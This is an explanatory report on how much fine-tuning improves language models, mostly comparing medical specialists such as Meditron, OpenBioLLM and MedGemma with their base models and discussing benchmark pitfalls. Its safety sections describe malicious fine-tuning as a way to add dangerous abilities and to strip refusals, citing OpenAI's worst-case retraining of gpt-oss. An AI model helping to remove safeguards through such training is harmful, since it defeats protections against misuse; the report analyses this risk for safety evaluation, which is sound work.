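# How much fine-tuning has improved AI models in medicine, biology, chemistry, code and cybersecurity

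## What is compared, and why it matters for safety arguments

Fine-tuning means further training an existing AI model, usually on much smaller and narrower data than it was first trained on. Companies and university groups have used it to turn general language models into specialists in medicine, biology, chemistry, code and cybersecurity. Some developers also sell fine-tuning for their closed models, which customers can use over the internet but cannot download. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model on specialist data, how much more can the model do?

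Buyers want to know how much fine-tuning improves a model so they can decide whether it is worth paying for. Developers also need to know because customers can fine-tune a model after its safety tests. Before release, developers test the model for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. A malicious customer could then use the developer's fine-tuning service to train the model in exactly the ability the tests found missing.

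### From base model to specialist

A language model is a large network of numerical settings, called weights, that predicts what comes next in a text. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights wherever its predictions are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions.

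That report uses "base model" only for the raw product of pretraining. In comparisons of specialists, the base model is whichever general model the specialist's makers started from, raw or already tuned to follow instructions. Whether they started from a raw or a tuned model can change scores considerably. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the raw version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, may not reliably produce a usable answer when the prompt contains no worked examples. A specialist built on it can gain points simply by learning to answer in the expected form.

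Continued pretraining trains the base model on more raw text, this time from one field, with the same next-word objective. For medicine, the text is typically research articles and clinical guidelines. Supervised fine-tuning uses example questions paired with good answers instead of raw text. Google Cloud describes it as adjusting the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and the supplied answers.

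Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The model attempts a task several times, a checker or grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, says the model must already succeed some of the time. If it never succeeds, there is nothing to reward. This kind of training therefore mostly strengthens abilities the model already partly has.

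Developers of specialist models often combine these methods. *ADEPT* (2025), a paper on continued pretraining for medicine and mathematics, mixed raw text with question-and-answer data. It also lists retrieval, in which the model looks up documents while answering, as a way to adapt a model to a field. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so any gain from it is not an effect of training.

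The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its model Olmo 3, which gives a sense of how much work comes before fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), followed by another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. Then came supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For the larger version, pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 of 56 days. Someone who fine-tunes a finished model starts with all of that work done and only has to do the last part.

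### What a fine-tuning service sells

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies data, and the company trains and hosts the model. For reinforcement learning on OpenAI's service, the customer uploads a set of prompts and a grader, which is a small program or a second model that scores each answer. The customer uses the trained model through OpenAI's ordinary interface and never holds the weights. The company can inspect the data, automatically screens every training file before use, and limits each file to 50,000 examples.

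That cap of 50,000 examples is small compared with the data used in continued pretraining. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens each, the examples would total 50 million tokens, 1/2,000 of the data in Olmo 3's 100-billion-token stage. OpenAI advises starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples.

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, narrowed access again on July 2, and will accept no new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft and Google still offer fine-tuning. In May 2026 Microsoft announced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 for approved customers on its Foundry platform, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes how customers can fine-tune Gemini models.

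### Where fine-tuning enters a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) essentially defines a safety case as an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Typically the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, and someone independent reviews it. The system is treated as unsafe until the argument is found convincing.

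Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective might be to keep the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event below a set limit. The scope covers who can use the system, how, and under what assumptions.

The simplest safety argument for a model of modest ability is that it could not cause serious harm even if someone tried to make it do so. A fine-tuning service complicates this, because the developer must make the argument for every model that customers could produce from the tested one. In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues include a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for additional training, which they measure against 10% of the computing used in pretraining. The argument holds if the tested model is well below the dangerous level of ability and further training could not plausibly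 close the gap. Judging this requires a numerical estimate of how much ability the additional training would add.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain, as a capable and well-funded attacker might, and then tested the result. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the "High" level in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). In biology, "High" means meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

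### Gain over the base, gap to the frontier, generation gain

A specialist model's score means little without other models' scores to compare it with. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model for chemistry. On a chemistry test, the base model scores 60 out of 100, the specialist scores 72, and the best general model on the market, a frontier model, scores 80. A few months later, the base model's developer releases a successor that scores 75 with no special chemistry training.

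| Comparison | How to calculate it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the base | Specialist minus its base model, same test, same conditions | 72 − 60 = +12 |
| Gap to the frontier | Specialist minus the best general model available at the time | 72 − 80 = −8 |
| Generation gain | Newer general model minus its predecessor | 75 − 60 = +15 |

The company can truthfully advertise a 12-point improvement, but its customers would still do better with the frontier model. Anyone who had waited for the successor would also have gained more than the fine-tuning provided.

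For a safety case, the gain over the base model matters most because it measures what fine-tuning adds to the model the developer is responsible for. Publications sometimes leave this figure out. Jeong and colleagues criticize makers of medical models for often comparing their models only with others of a different size and design, which doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

The gap to the frontier helps show whether fine-tuning has created an ability that no existing model had. When Wallace and colleagues compared their retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, gpt-oss did worse on most tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so for a fine-tuning service, because the stronger general model may refuse requests that the retrained one will answer. The generation gain provides a scale for judging how much fine-tuning adds. A developer who already plans for the next model's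 abilities has less to fear from a customer whose fine-tuning improves a model by half as much as a new generation would.

### Why ten points are not always ten points

Tests stop at 100, and points near the top are scarcer than points in the middle. One way to allow for this is to ask what share of the base model's errors the training removed. With S for the specialist's score and B for the base model's:

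share of errors removed = (S − B) / (100 − B)

A ten-point gain removes a larger share of a model's errors when its starting score is higher. A specialist that improves from 50 to 60 out of 100 removes 20% of its errors (10 of 50 missing points), while one that improves from 85 to 95 removes 67% (10 of 15).

Specialist training that removes 20% of a model's errors adds ten points to a base score of 50% but only three to a base score of 85%. Gains in points will therefore shrink as general models improve, even if the training remains equally effective, so shrinking gains alone don't show that specialist training is losing its value.

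The formula is unstable when scores are close to 100. A base model that scores 95 on a 164-question test has missed about eight questions, so one lucky answer removes an eighth of its errors. The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible, which is not always true. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 hard problems from a popular 500-problem coding test. About 59% of them, some 82 problems or 16% of the whole test, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 in six months, which removed 24% of the errors if the maximum is 100. If none of the 82 faulty problems could be solved, the maximum was about 84, and the same rise removed about 69%.

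### What distorts the comparisons

Unequal prompting can make a fine-tuned model appear better than its base when it isn't. Trivial details of a prompt's layout affect how models perform, so a team that tunes a prompt for its specialist model and then uses it for both models puts the base model at a disadvantage. Jeong and colleagues tested this with Clinical-Camel, a medical model built from Llama 2. When each model had its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel beat its base by a statistically significant margin on none of the medical knowledge tests and lost on 36.4% of them. When both used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won on 54.5% and lost on none. In one instance, the two models' best prompts differed mainly in whether asterisks or hash signs marked the headings. Across all the medical language models in that set of tests, given no worked examples, the win rate was 9.0% when each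 model had its own best prompt and only statistically significant wins counted. It rose to 74.2% when both models used the medical model's prompt and any lead counted as a win.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in the training data. OpenAI compares it to giving students the exam in advance, which improves the scores even of those who do not memorise the answers. In its study of the coding test, OpenAI examined one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The effect on a comparison depends on which model's training data contains the test questions. If they are in the specialist's extra training data, its measured gain over the base model is too large. If they are in the base model's pretraining data, they raise the starting score and can hide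 a real gain. If only the newer general model has seen them, the measured gain between generations is too large.

Reinforcement learning results need particular care. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which meaningless rewards were as effective as correct ones because the training data was contaminated. The model was apparently recalling what it had already seen. They also cite cases where fixing the prompt format raised the score more than reinforcement learning did.

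The refusal effect is the part of a score change that comes from a model agreeing to answer. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused, while human experts score roughly 20%. After Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained it, it scored higher than the experts. Some of that rise came from knowledge the model already had, so the full rise overstates the new ability. A fairer baseline is a version of the released model that no longer refuses, and the team reported results for one throughout. In cybersecurity, the released model never refused, so there was no refusal effect. Retraining improved its score on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error.

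Losing refusals is harmful because they are one of a developer's safeguards. But an argument that a model is unable to do something dangerous should not rely on its refusals. Developers who confuse refusal with inability in a safety case will misjudge how much training can add to the model's capabilities.

Small test sets leave room for luck. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share, its typical distance from the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions, is

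standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The Python coding test HumanEval has 164 problems. If a model solves 80% of them, the standard error of its score is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 164) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here about 74% to 86%. When two models both score near 80%, their errors combine, and a gap of less than nine points could be due to chance.

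Comparing two models question by question takes little extra work and cancels part of the noise, because the same questions are usually hard for both. If their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed to tell them apart on HumanEval falls from nine points to about six. The method should suit a base model and its specialized version, since they should agree more than most pairs. Noise increases, however, when questions come in groups. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive estimate, which treats every question as independent.

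Many published gains are smaller than these margins. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. Some of the medical image tests that Jeong and colleagues used had 25 questions per subject, which gives a standard error of almost 10 percentage points at a score of 60%.

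### Why legitimate specialists serve as evidence

The most direct way to learn what a malicious customer could achieve is to fine-tune a model as that customer would. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, but few others have done the same. Wallace and colleagues write that they had little earlier work on open-weight releases to draw on, and their experiment assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Researchers who publish such work must also withhold details that would help real attackers, which makes the results harder to check.

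Many specialist models built for legitimate purposes are public. Their makers usually name the base model and publish scores, because papers and sales depend on them, and outsiders can rerun many of the comparisons. Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning for general science or security skills could also produce harmful capability as a by-product, since much of the underlying knowledge is the same. Whether the gains made by honest and often well-funded teams carry over to a malicious customer is a separate question, but these teams have strong reasons to make their models as good as they can and to publish when they succeed.

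## Twelve medical models tested against their own base models

When a company released a stronger open model in 2023 or 2024, a medical version usually followed. Most of the teams behind these versions continued pretraining the model on articles from PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical research, and then reported better scores on medical exam questions. Jeong and colleagues retested twelve of these medical models, ten language models and two that also read images, against the exact models they were built from. The first version of their study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covered seven language models and only exam-style questions. The extended version added three more models, questions about clinical notes, and a round of further fine-tuning. All twelve medical models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how well current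 models perform, but few later studies have compared medical models with their base models as carefully.

### How the comparison worked

Each specialist had the same design as its base model and the same number of weights (70 billion for a model labelled 70B). With everything else equal, any difference in score had to come from the medical training. Nine papers introduced the twelve specialists. Six of those papers included a comparison with the base model, and none tested whether the gain was larger than chance would produce.

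Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt separately for each model and test. They used one layout written by hand and ten generated at random, which asked the same thing but differed in capital letters, punctuation and spacing. They also drew ten sets of three worked examples from each test's training questions. They tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 practice questions and used the best one on the real test. If a medical model's developers had published a recommended layout, as BioMistral's had, Jeong and colleagues kept it and searched only over the examples.

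To decide which model won, the researchers built a new test of the original length by drawing questions from the original at random, with repeats allowed. They subtracted the base model's score on this test from the specialist's, and repeated the whole process 10,000 times. The specialist won if the middle 95% of the differences lay entirely above zero, and lost if it lay entirely below. Anything else was a tie. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so a few of the wins and losses are probably due to chance.

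Counting statistically insignificant differences as ties changes the results a lot on small tests. LLaVA-Med, one of the image models, scored higher than its base model on five of eight tests, but only one of those leads was statistically significant.

### Mostly ties and losses

The exam-type questions came from 13 tests of medical knowledge, including licensing exams. The clinical-note questions used real hospital notes, which are full of jargon, abbreviations and grammatical errors and don't look much like PubMed articles. The table gives wins, ties and losses for the ten language models when the prompt contained three worked examples.

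| Specialist | Base model | Extra training data | Exam-type tests (won–tied–lost) | Clinical-note tests (won–tied–lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-v2-70B | Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | Medical questions, instructions, flashcards | Excluded | 0–1–2 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | Undisclosed | 4–9–0 | 0–0–3 |
| Med42-v1-70B | Llama 2 70B, raw | Medical questions, flashcards, general conversations | Excluded | 2–1–0 |
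| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B, raw | Clinical guidelines, PubMed | 0–9–4 | 1–1–1 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama 2 70B, raw | Conversations, PubMed, exam questions | 0–7–4 | 0–1–2 |
| Med42-v2-8B | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | As for Med42-v2-70B | Excluded | 2–0–1 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B, raw | Undisclosed | 1–8–4 | 1–0–2 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B, raw | Clinical guidelines, PubMed | 0–3–10 | 1–0–2 |
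| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B v0.1, instruction-tuned | PubMed | 6–7–0 | 1–0–2 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | PubMed | 0–1–12 | 0–1–2 |

The Med42 models have no exam results because their makers had trained them on the exams' question sets. For the same reason, Clinical-Camel has results on only 11 of the 13 tests.

On the exam-type tests, the specialists won 12.4% of comparisons, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%. On clinical notes they won 26.7%, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%, but those figures rest on just 30 comparisons, ten models on three tests. In two of those tests, the models had to say what an abbreviation in a note stood for, and in the other they had to decide whether one statement followed from another. Tests with full-length notes were left out because the notes were too long to fit in the prompt alongside three examples. Without examples in the prompt, the researchers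 could use eight clinical-note tests, and the specialists did better, winning 28% of comparisons and losing 36%.

Many of the losses also had more to do with the form of the answer than with medical knowledge. BioMedGPT-LM often refused to answer questions about clinical notes or wrote something irrelevant. When the researchers forced every model to choose one of the answer letters, the specialists' losses on the exam-type tests fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while their wins fell only from 12.4% to 11.2%. So the medical training had made some models worse at following instructions without changing much of what they knew.

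The choice of prompt could reverse these results, as it did for Clinical-Camel on the exam questions, and this also happened on the other kinds of test. With no worked examples, the medical language models' win rate on clinical notes was 28% under the strict rules, but 60% when each medical model and its base model both used the prompt that worked best for the medical model and any lead counted as a win. The same changes raised the image models' win rate from 6.3% to 62.5%.

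### The models that did improve

BioMistral was the only specialist to come out ahead of its base model on the exam-type tests both with and without worked examples. It never lost to its base model on these tests, although both scored poorly. OpenBioLLM-70B came out ahead only with examples, and Clinical-Camel only without them.

Clinical-Camel and Med42-v1-70B stood out on clinical notes. Without worked examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel beat its base model on seven of eight tests and Med42-v1-70B did so on six, and neither lost any. Both gained around 20 points or more on some tests that asked whether a full-length note showed that the patient had a condition such as asthma or diabetes. But both started from raw Llama 2 and were trained on conversations, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel lost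 two of three tests. Med42-v1-70B still won two of three, so its improvement probably went beyond learning how to answer. Med42-v2-8B also won more tests than it lost, both with and without examples.

The image models performed about the same as their base models. With three examples in the prompt, Med-Flamingo tied with its base model on all eight tests. LLaVA-Med did better than its base model on one test, the same on five and worse on two.

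### After training on the task itself

A medical model might still be a better starting point for someone who plans to train it further. Jeong and colleagues tested this by running supervised fine-tuning on both models in each pair, using the training questions that came with each test. They used low-rank adapters, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

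On exam-style questions, the medical models won 53.8% of comparisons with their base models and lost none. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points. Models based on Llama 3 tended to win less often than those based on Llama 2, perhaps because Llama 3's training had already covered more of the material. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. The image models won one comparison, tied four and lost one.

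Models that had struggled with clinical notes did well after training on good examples of the task, and earlier medical pretraining added almost nothing. Estimates of what fine-tuning can do should treat the two kinds of training separately, because the poor results for medical pretraining don't apply to training on the task itself.

### Journal cases and hospital documents

A second test, by Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, used material that the medical models had probably not trained on. The researchers expected the medical models to do better than general models, but they mostly did worse. The results appeared in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024), and the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* published the final version as *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025). The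 test included 140 multiple-choice case challenges from the medical journal *JAMA* and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, along with tasks such as summarising notes and assigning billing codes. Nobody can confirm that all of this material was new to the medical models, since OpenBioLLM's makers, for one, did not report their training data.

OpenBioLLM-70B scored 66.4% on the *JAMA* cases against 65.0% for Llama 3 70B, a lead of two questions. On the *New England Journal* cases it scored slightly lower, at 74.1% against 74.6%. The smaller OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30.0% on the *New England Journal* cases, far below the 64.3% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Meditron-7B scored 4.9% on the same cases, well below chance, so it was mostly failing to give a readable answer.

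Fine-tuning did the clearest harm in a task about long patient records, where the correct response to some questions was that the record did not contain the information. Llama 3 70B answered these questions correctly 91.7% of the time, and its medical version, OpenBioLLM-70B, did so 62.9% of the time. For the 8B models, the figures were 56.3% and 1.6%. A doctor would have good reason to prefer the general model even if both knew the same medicine.

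Dorfner and colleagues used looser controls than Jeong and colleagues. They did not search for each model's best prompt, and they did not always use the exact base. They compared BioMistral with version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned 7B model, but its makers had started from version 0.1. *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters. On the patient-record task, BioMistral scored 26.7, version 0.1 scored 30.0 and version 0.2 scored 57.4. Comparing BioMistral with version 0.2 makes medical training appear to have lowered its score by 31 points, when its score was three points below that of its real base. The other 27 points come from Mistral's improvement between the two versions.

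Dada and colleagues used the correct version for BioMistral and still found little benefit from fine-tuning. Of 12 medical models, 11 scored below their base models on at least one of six clinical tasks, and four did so on all six. Med42-v2-70B's makers had reported an average gain of 2.8 points on exam questions, but the model scored 15.1 points below its base on the harder tasks with long documents. The two studies share authors, tasks and several models, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

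The first Med42 did well again in the test by Dorfner and colleagues. On the *New England Journal* cases, it scored 56.5% against 43.5% for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, a gain of 13 points that removed 23% of the errors. But Meta's next-generation model, Llama 3 70B, scored 74.6% with no special medical training, 31 points more than the Llama 2 model. Even the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, about a ninth the size of Med42, beat it by eight points.

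### Was there anything new to learn?

The medical training may have given these models little new material. Almost all the models that Jeong and colleagues tested used PubMed as their main source, and open datasets commonly used to pretrain general models often include PubMed already. Training on it again shouldn't be expected to add much. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a team could gain from private data, such as unpublished hospital records or laboratory results. The study also used only multiple-choice and similar closed questions, and Jeong and colleagues accept that medical training might help more with open-ended work.

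Training has more room to help where the base model is weak. The best example among these studies is in German, where medical training text is scarcer than in English. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) filtered 428 million German web documents down to 7.3 million medical ones. They used these to continue pretraining three instruction-tuned models, two from the French company Mistral and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. They then merged each trained model with its base, blending the two sets of weights, to recover the ability to follow instructions. The table shows average scores on four German medical tests.

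| Base model | Base score | Specialist score | Gain over the base | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.5 | +6.7 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 65.3 | +6.2 | 15% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 74.9 | +3.0 | 11% |

The gain at 24B is less than half the gain at 7B in points, but the share of errors removed fell much less. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 24B gain is small enough to be chance, while the gains at 7B are not.

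Choosing a better base model would have helped more than the medical training did. Without any medical training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 9.3 points higher than Mistral 7B and also outscored the German medical model made from Mistral.

Doll and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to compare pairs of written answers. The Qwen specialist beat its own base in 66% of comparisons, and training raised Qwen's win rate against the much larger Mistral Small from 9% to 31%. At 24B, GPT-4.1-mini chose the base model's answers more often than the specialist's. The 7B Mistral specialist mixed languages in 207 of the 216 answers checked, up from 12 before training.

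A judge of this kind can reward a medical tone as well as medical knowledge. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), from the same group, followed eight smaller Qwen models through German medical training. The models typically reached 90% of their eventual gain in the judge's preference after 1.7 billion tokens, and 90% of their gain in exam accuracy after 3.5 billion. The difference just missed statistical significance, but the judge's scores for clarity and helpfulness also levelled off early, while its scores for factual accuracy kept rising until the end. Some of the large rise in the earlier study's win rates therefore probably came from style. Of the eight Qwen models, the smallest finished slightly below its base on exam questions, and one of the two largest finished slightly below its base in the judge's preference.

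### What later medical models did differently

By 2026 researchers had largely moved on from these specialist models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on 30 medical tests but left out the older medical models because they and their bases were severely outdated. The six newer medical models it included mostly beat their bases. One of them was Google's MedGemma. In a separate controlled comparison, *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026), MedGemma's 4B version scored 6.8 points above its base.

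Several newer teams relied less on further training on research articles and more on reinforcement learning. The Chinese company Baichuan trained its M2 model to reason before answering, using a verifier system to score its attempts. On questions with checkable answers, M2's average win rate against other models was 55.2%, compared with 50.0% for its base, Qwen2.5 32B. The base had no reasoning training, so the five-point difference combines the effects of learning medicine and learning to reason. Qwen3 30B, a newer general reasoning model of similar size, scored 55.9%.

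Baichuan's larger M3 is a better test, because Warner and colleagues compared it with a version of Qwen3 235B that already reasoned. M3 scored about the same as Qwen3 on the checkable questions (59.8% against 60.3%) but clearly higher on the open-ended ones (56.8% against 51.6%). This supports the suspicion that multiple-choice tests don't measure some of what medical training adds, although language models graded the open-ended answers and may have scored M3 higher because of its style.

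General models also kept improving. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which two newer medical models, MedGemma 4B and BioMed-R1 8B, scored about 17% and 20% higher than their base models in relative terms. Qwen3 8B, which had no medical fine-tuning, had the highest average in that test.

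## MedGemma and its base models

Google's MedGemma models gained far more from medical training than most of the older models that Jeong and colleagues tested. Google built the first MedGemma models in 2025 from Gemma 3, its general open model, in two sizes, with 4 billion (4B) and 27 billion (27B) parameters. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) compares each one with the Gemma 3 model of the same size on MedQA, a test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. MedGemma 4B scored 64.4%, compared with 50.7% for Gemma 3 4B, and MedGemma 27B scored 87.7%, compared with 74.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

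Google released MedGemma 1.5, again based on Gemma 3 but only at 4B, in January 2026, and MedGemma 2, based on Gemma 4, in December 2026. Google ran most of the tests of all three MedGemma versions. The study of the first models, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Medicine* in October 2026 with the same headline gains over Gemma 3.

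### What Google added to Gemma 3

For text, Google took about 198,500 training questions from seven existing collections, including 9,275 from MedQA itself. A large general model, prompted each time with five of the existing questions, wrote another 200,000. The same model then answered the questions, and Google trained MedGemma to reproduce both its answers and the probabilities it gave to different possible next words, a method called distillation. Google then used reinforcement learning on the existing questions.

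The text-only 27B model got no other medical training. Google did not continue pretraining either size on medical text, because Gemma 3's original training data was already broad and very large. Most makers of the older medical models had relied on that step.

The 4B model also accepts images, which took two further stages of training. Google first retrained the vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers the language model can use, on more than 33 million medical images paired with text. All but about 635,000 of these were small patches from microscope slides of tissue. Google then continued pretraining the language model with the new encoder, with medical images making up 10% of the mix. In both stages, Google also included the original general data so that the model would keep its other abilities.

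MedGemma scored lower than Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. The 4B model scored 39.1% against Gemma 3's 43.6%, and the 27B model scored 60.2% against 67.5%. Google calls these decreases minor. It took Gemma 3's scores from an earlier publication, so the test conditions may have differed.

### Exam questions

The table shows four text tests. MedMCQA contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA asks about the findings of research abstracts. MedXpertQA is a harder exam for specialists, and Google used training questions only from the other three tests.

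| Test | Size | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gain over the base | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 4B | 50.7 | 64.4 | +13.7 | 28% |
| MedQA | 27B | 74.9 | 87.7 | +12.8 | 51% |
| MedMCQA | 4B | 45.4 | 55.7 | +10.3 | 19% |
| MedMCQA | 27B | 62.6 | 74.2 | +11.6 | 31% |
| PubMedQA | 4B | 68.4 | 73.4 | +5.0 | 16% |
| PubMedQA | 27B | 73.4 | 76.8 | +3.4 | 13% |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 4B | 11.6 | 14.2 | +2.6 | 3% |
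| MedXpertQA (text) | 27B | 15.7 | 25.7 | +10.0 | 12% |

MedGemma 4B and 27B gained about the same number of points over their base models on MedQA, but the 27B model's gain eliminated nearly twice as large a share of its base model's errors. If medical training became less useful as base models improved, that share should have been smaller for the 27B model. The larger model may have been able to learn more from the teacher model. It also had to learn only text, while the 4B model had to learn images as well.

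Part of the difference may come from how Google ran the test. It labels the 27B MedGemma score "with test-time scaling", meaning the model used extra computing while answering, but Gemma 3's score has no such label. A version of MedGemma 27B that also reads images scored 85.3% in a later Google test with a single run per question. That score would mean 41% fewer errors than Gemma 3 instead of 51%, still well above the 28% reduction at 4B.

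The MedQA gains also partly reflect training on exam questions. The models had no such training for MedXpertQA, where the 4B model gained only 2.6 points and the 27B model gained 10. MedXpertQA is much harder, so point gains on the two tests can't be compared directly, but the larger model's improvement clearly carried over to unfamiliar questions. The PubMedQA gains are small enough to be due to chance on a test of 500 questions.

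The 27B model also did better than Gemma 3 as a simulated doctor, questioning a patient played by another model, ordering tests and making a diagnosis. On 200 cases from a source that Google had not used in training, it was right 46.0% of the time, against 35.2% for Gemma 3. On 215 cases derived from MedQA, it scored 56.2% and Gemma 3 scored 50.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Medical images

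The gains on images were larger. The next table reports accuracy for the microscope, skin and eye tests, and F1 scores, which penalise both missed conditions and false alarms, for the chest X-ray tests.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gain over the base | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope slides | 37.1 | 69.8 | +32.7 | 42.2 |
| Skin conditions | 52.5 | 71.8 | +19.3 | 66.9 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 14.4 | 64.9 | +50.5 | 20.3 |
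| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 32.6 | 48.1 | +15.5 | 26.2 |
| Chest X-rays (ChestX-ray14) | 32.0 | 50.1 | +18.1 | 31.4 |
| MedQA, for comparison | 50.7 | 64.4 | +13.7 | 74.9 |

Medical training removed 52% of the base model's errors on the microscope slides, 41% on the skin conditions and 59% on the eye images, compared with 28% on MedQA.

The last column suggests why. On MedQA, the larger general model beat MedGemma 4B by ten points without the added medical training. On most of the image tests, size made little difference. Gemma 3 27B was only slightly better than Gemma 3 4B on microscope slides, and slightly worse on chest X-rays. A larger model can make better use of its training data, but that probably does not help with material the data barely included. Google added medical images but no raw medical text, which fits this explanation, although it has not published how many medical images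 were in Gemma 3's data. Size did help with skin images, perhaps because photographs of skin are common on the web and Gemma 3 had seen more of them.

The 50-point gain on eye disease is partly due to the test. The model had to assign each image one of five grades, so random guessing would score 20%, and Gemma 3 4B scored below that. MedGemma had trained on 199,258 images from the same source, so it may have learned how often each grade occurs there as well as what the disease looks like. The two chest X-ray tests are better evidence of improvement because Google did not use either collection in training.

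MedGemma improved much less at reasoning about images. On the MedXpertQA questions that include images, it scored 24.4% and Gemma 3 4B scored 22.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

### MedGemma 1.5

With MedGemma 1.5, Google extended the 4B model to three-dimensional scans, whole microscope slides and laboratory reports. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) mostly compares the new version with the first MedGemma. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also compares it with Gemma 3 on the new tasks.

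Much of the new training data came from hospitals and clinics. It included about 606,000 chest X-rays with reports from a hospital system in India, 283,000 CT studies and 168,000 MRI studies from American clinics, and 336,000 whole-slide images with pathologists' diagnoses. Google also changed the distillation by using an improved general teacher and training extra teachers on the CT, MRI and slide data.

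On questions about whether a scan showed a particular condition, Gemma 3 4B scored 54.5% for CT and 51.1% for MRI, which is close to guessing because half the correct answers were yes. MedGemma 1.5 did better, at 61.1% and 64.7%, but was still far from reliable. The models were also asked to draw a box around part of a chest X-ray. Gemma 3's boxes had an average overlap of 5.7% with the correct ones, and MedGemma 1.5's had 38.0%.

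The biggest gain was in describing whole pathology slides, where the score rose from 2.3 to 49.4. This test measures how closely the model's wording matches the pathologist's diagnosis, so a correct answer phrased differently can lose points. Some of the gain probably comes from learning how pathologists write.

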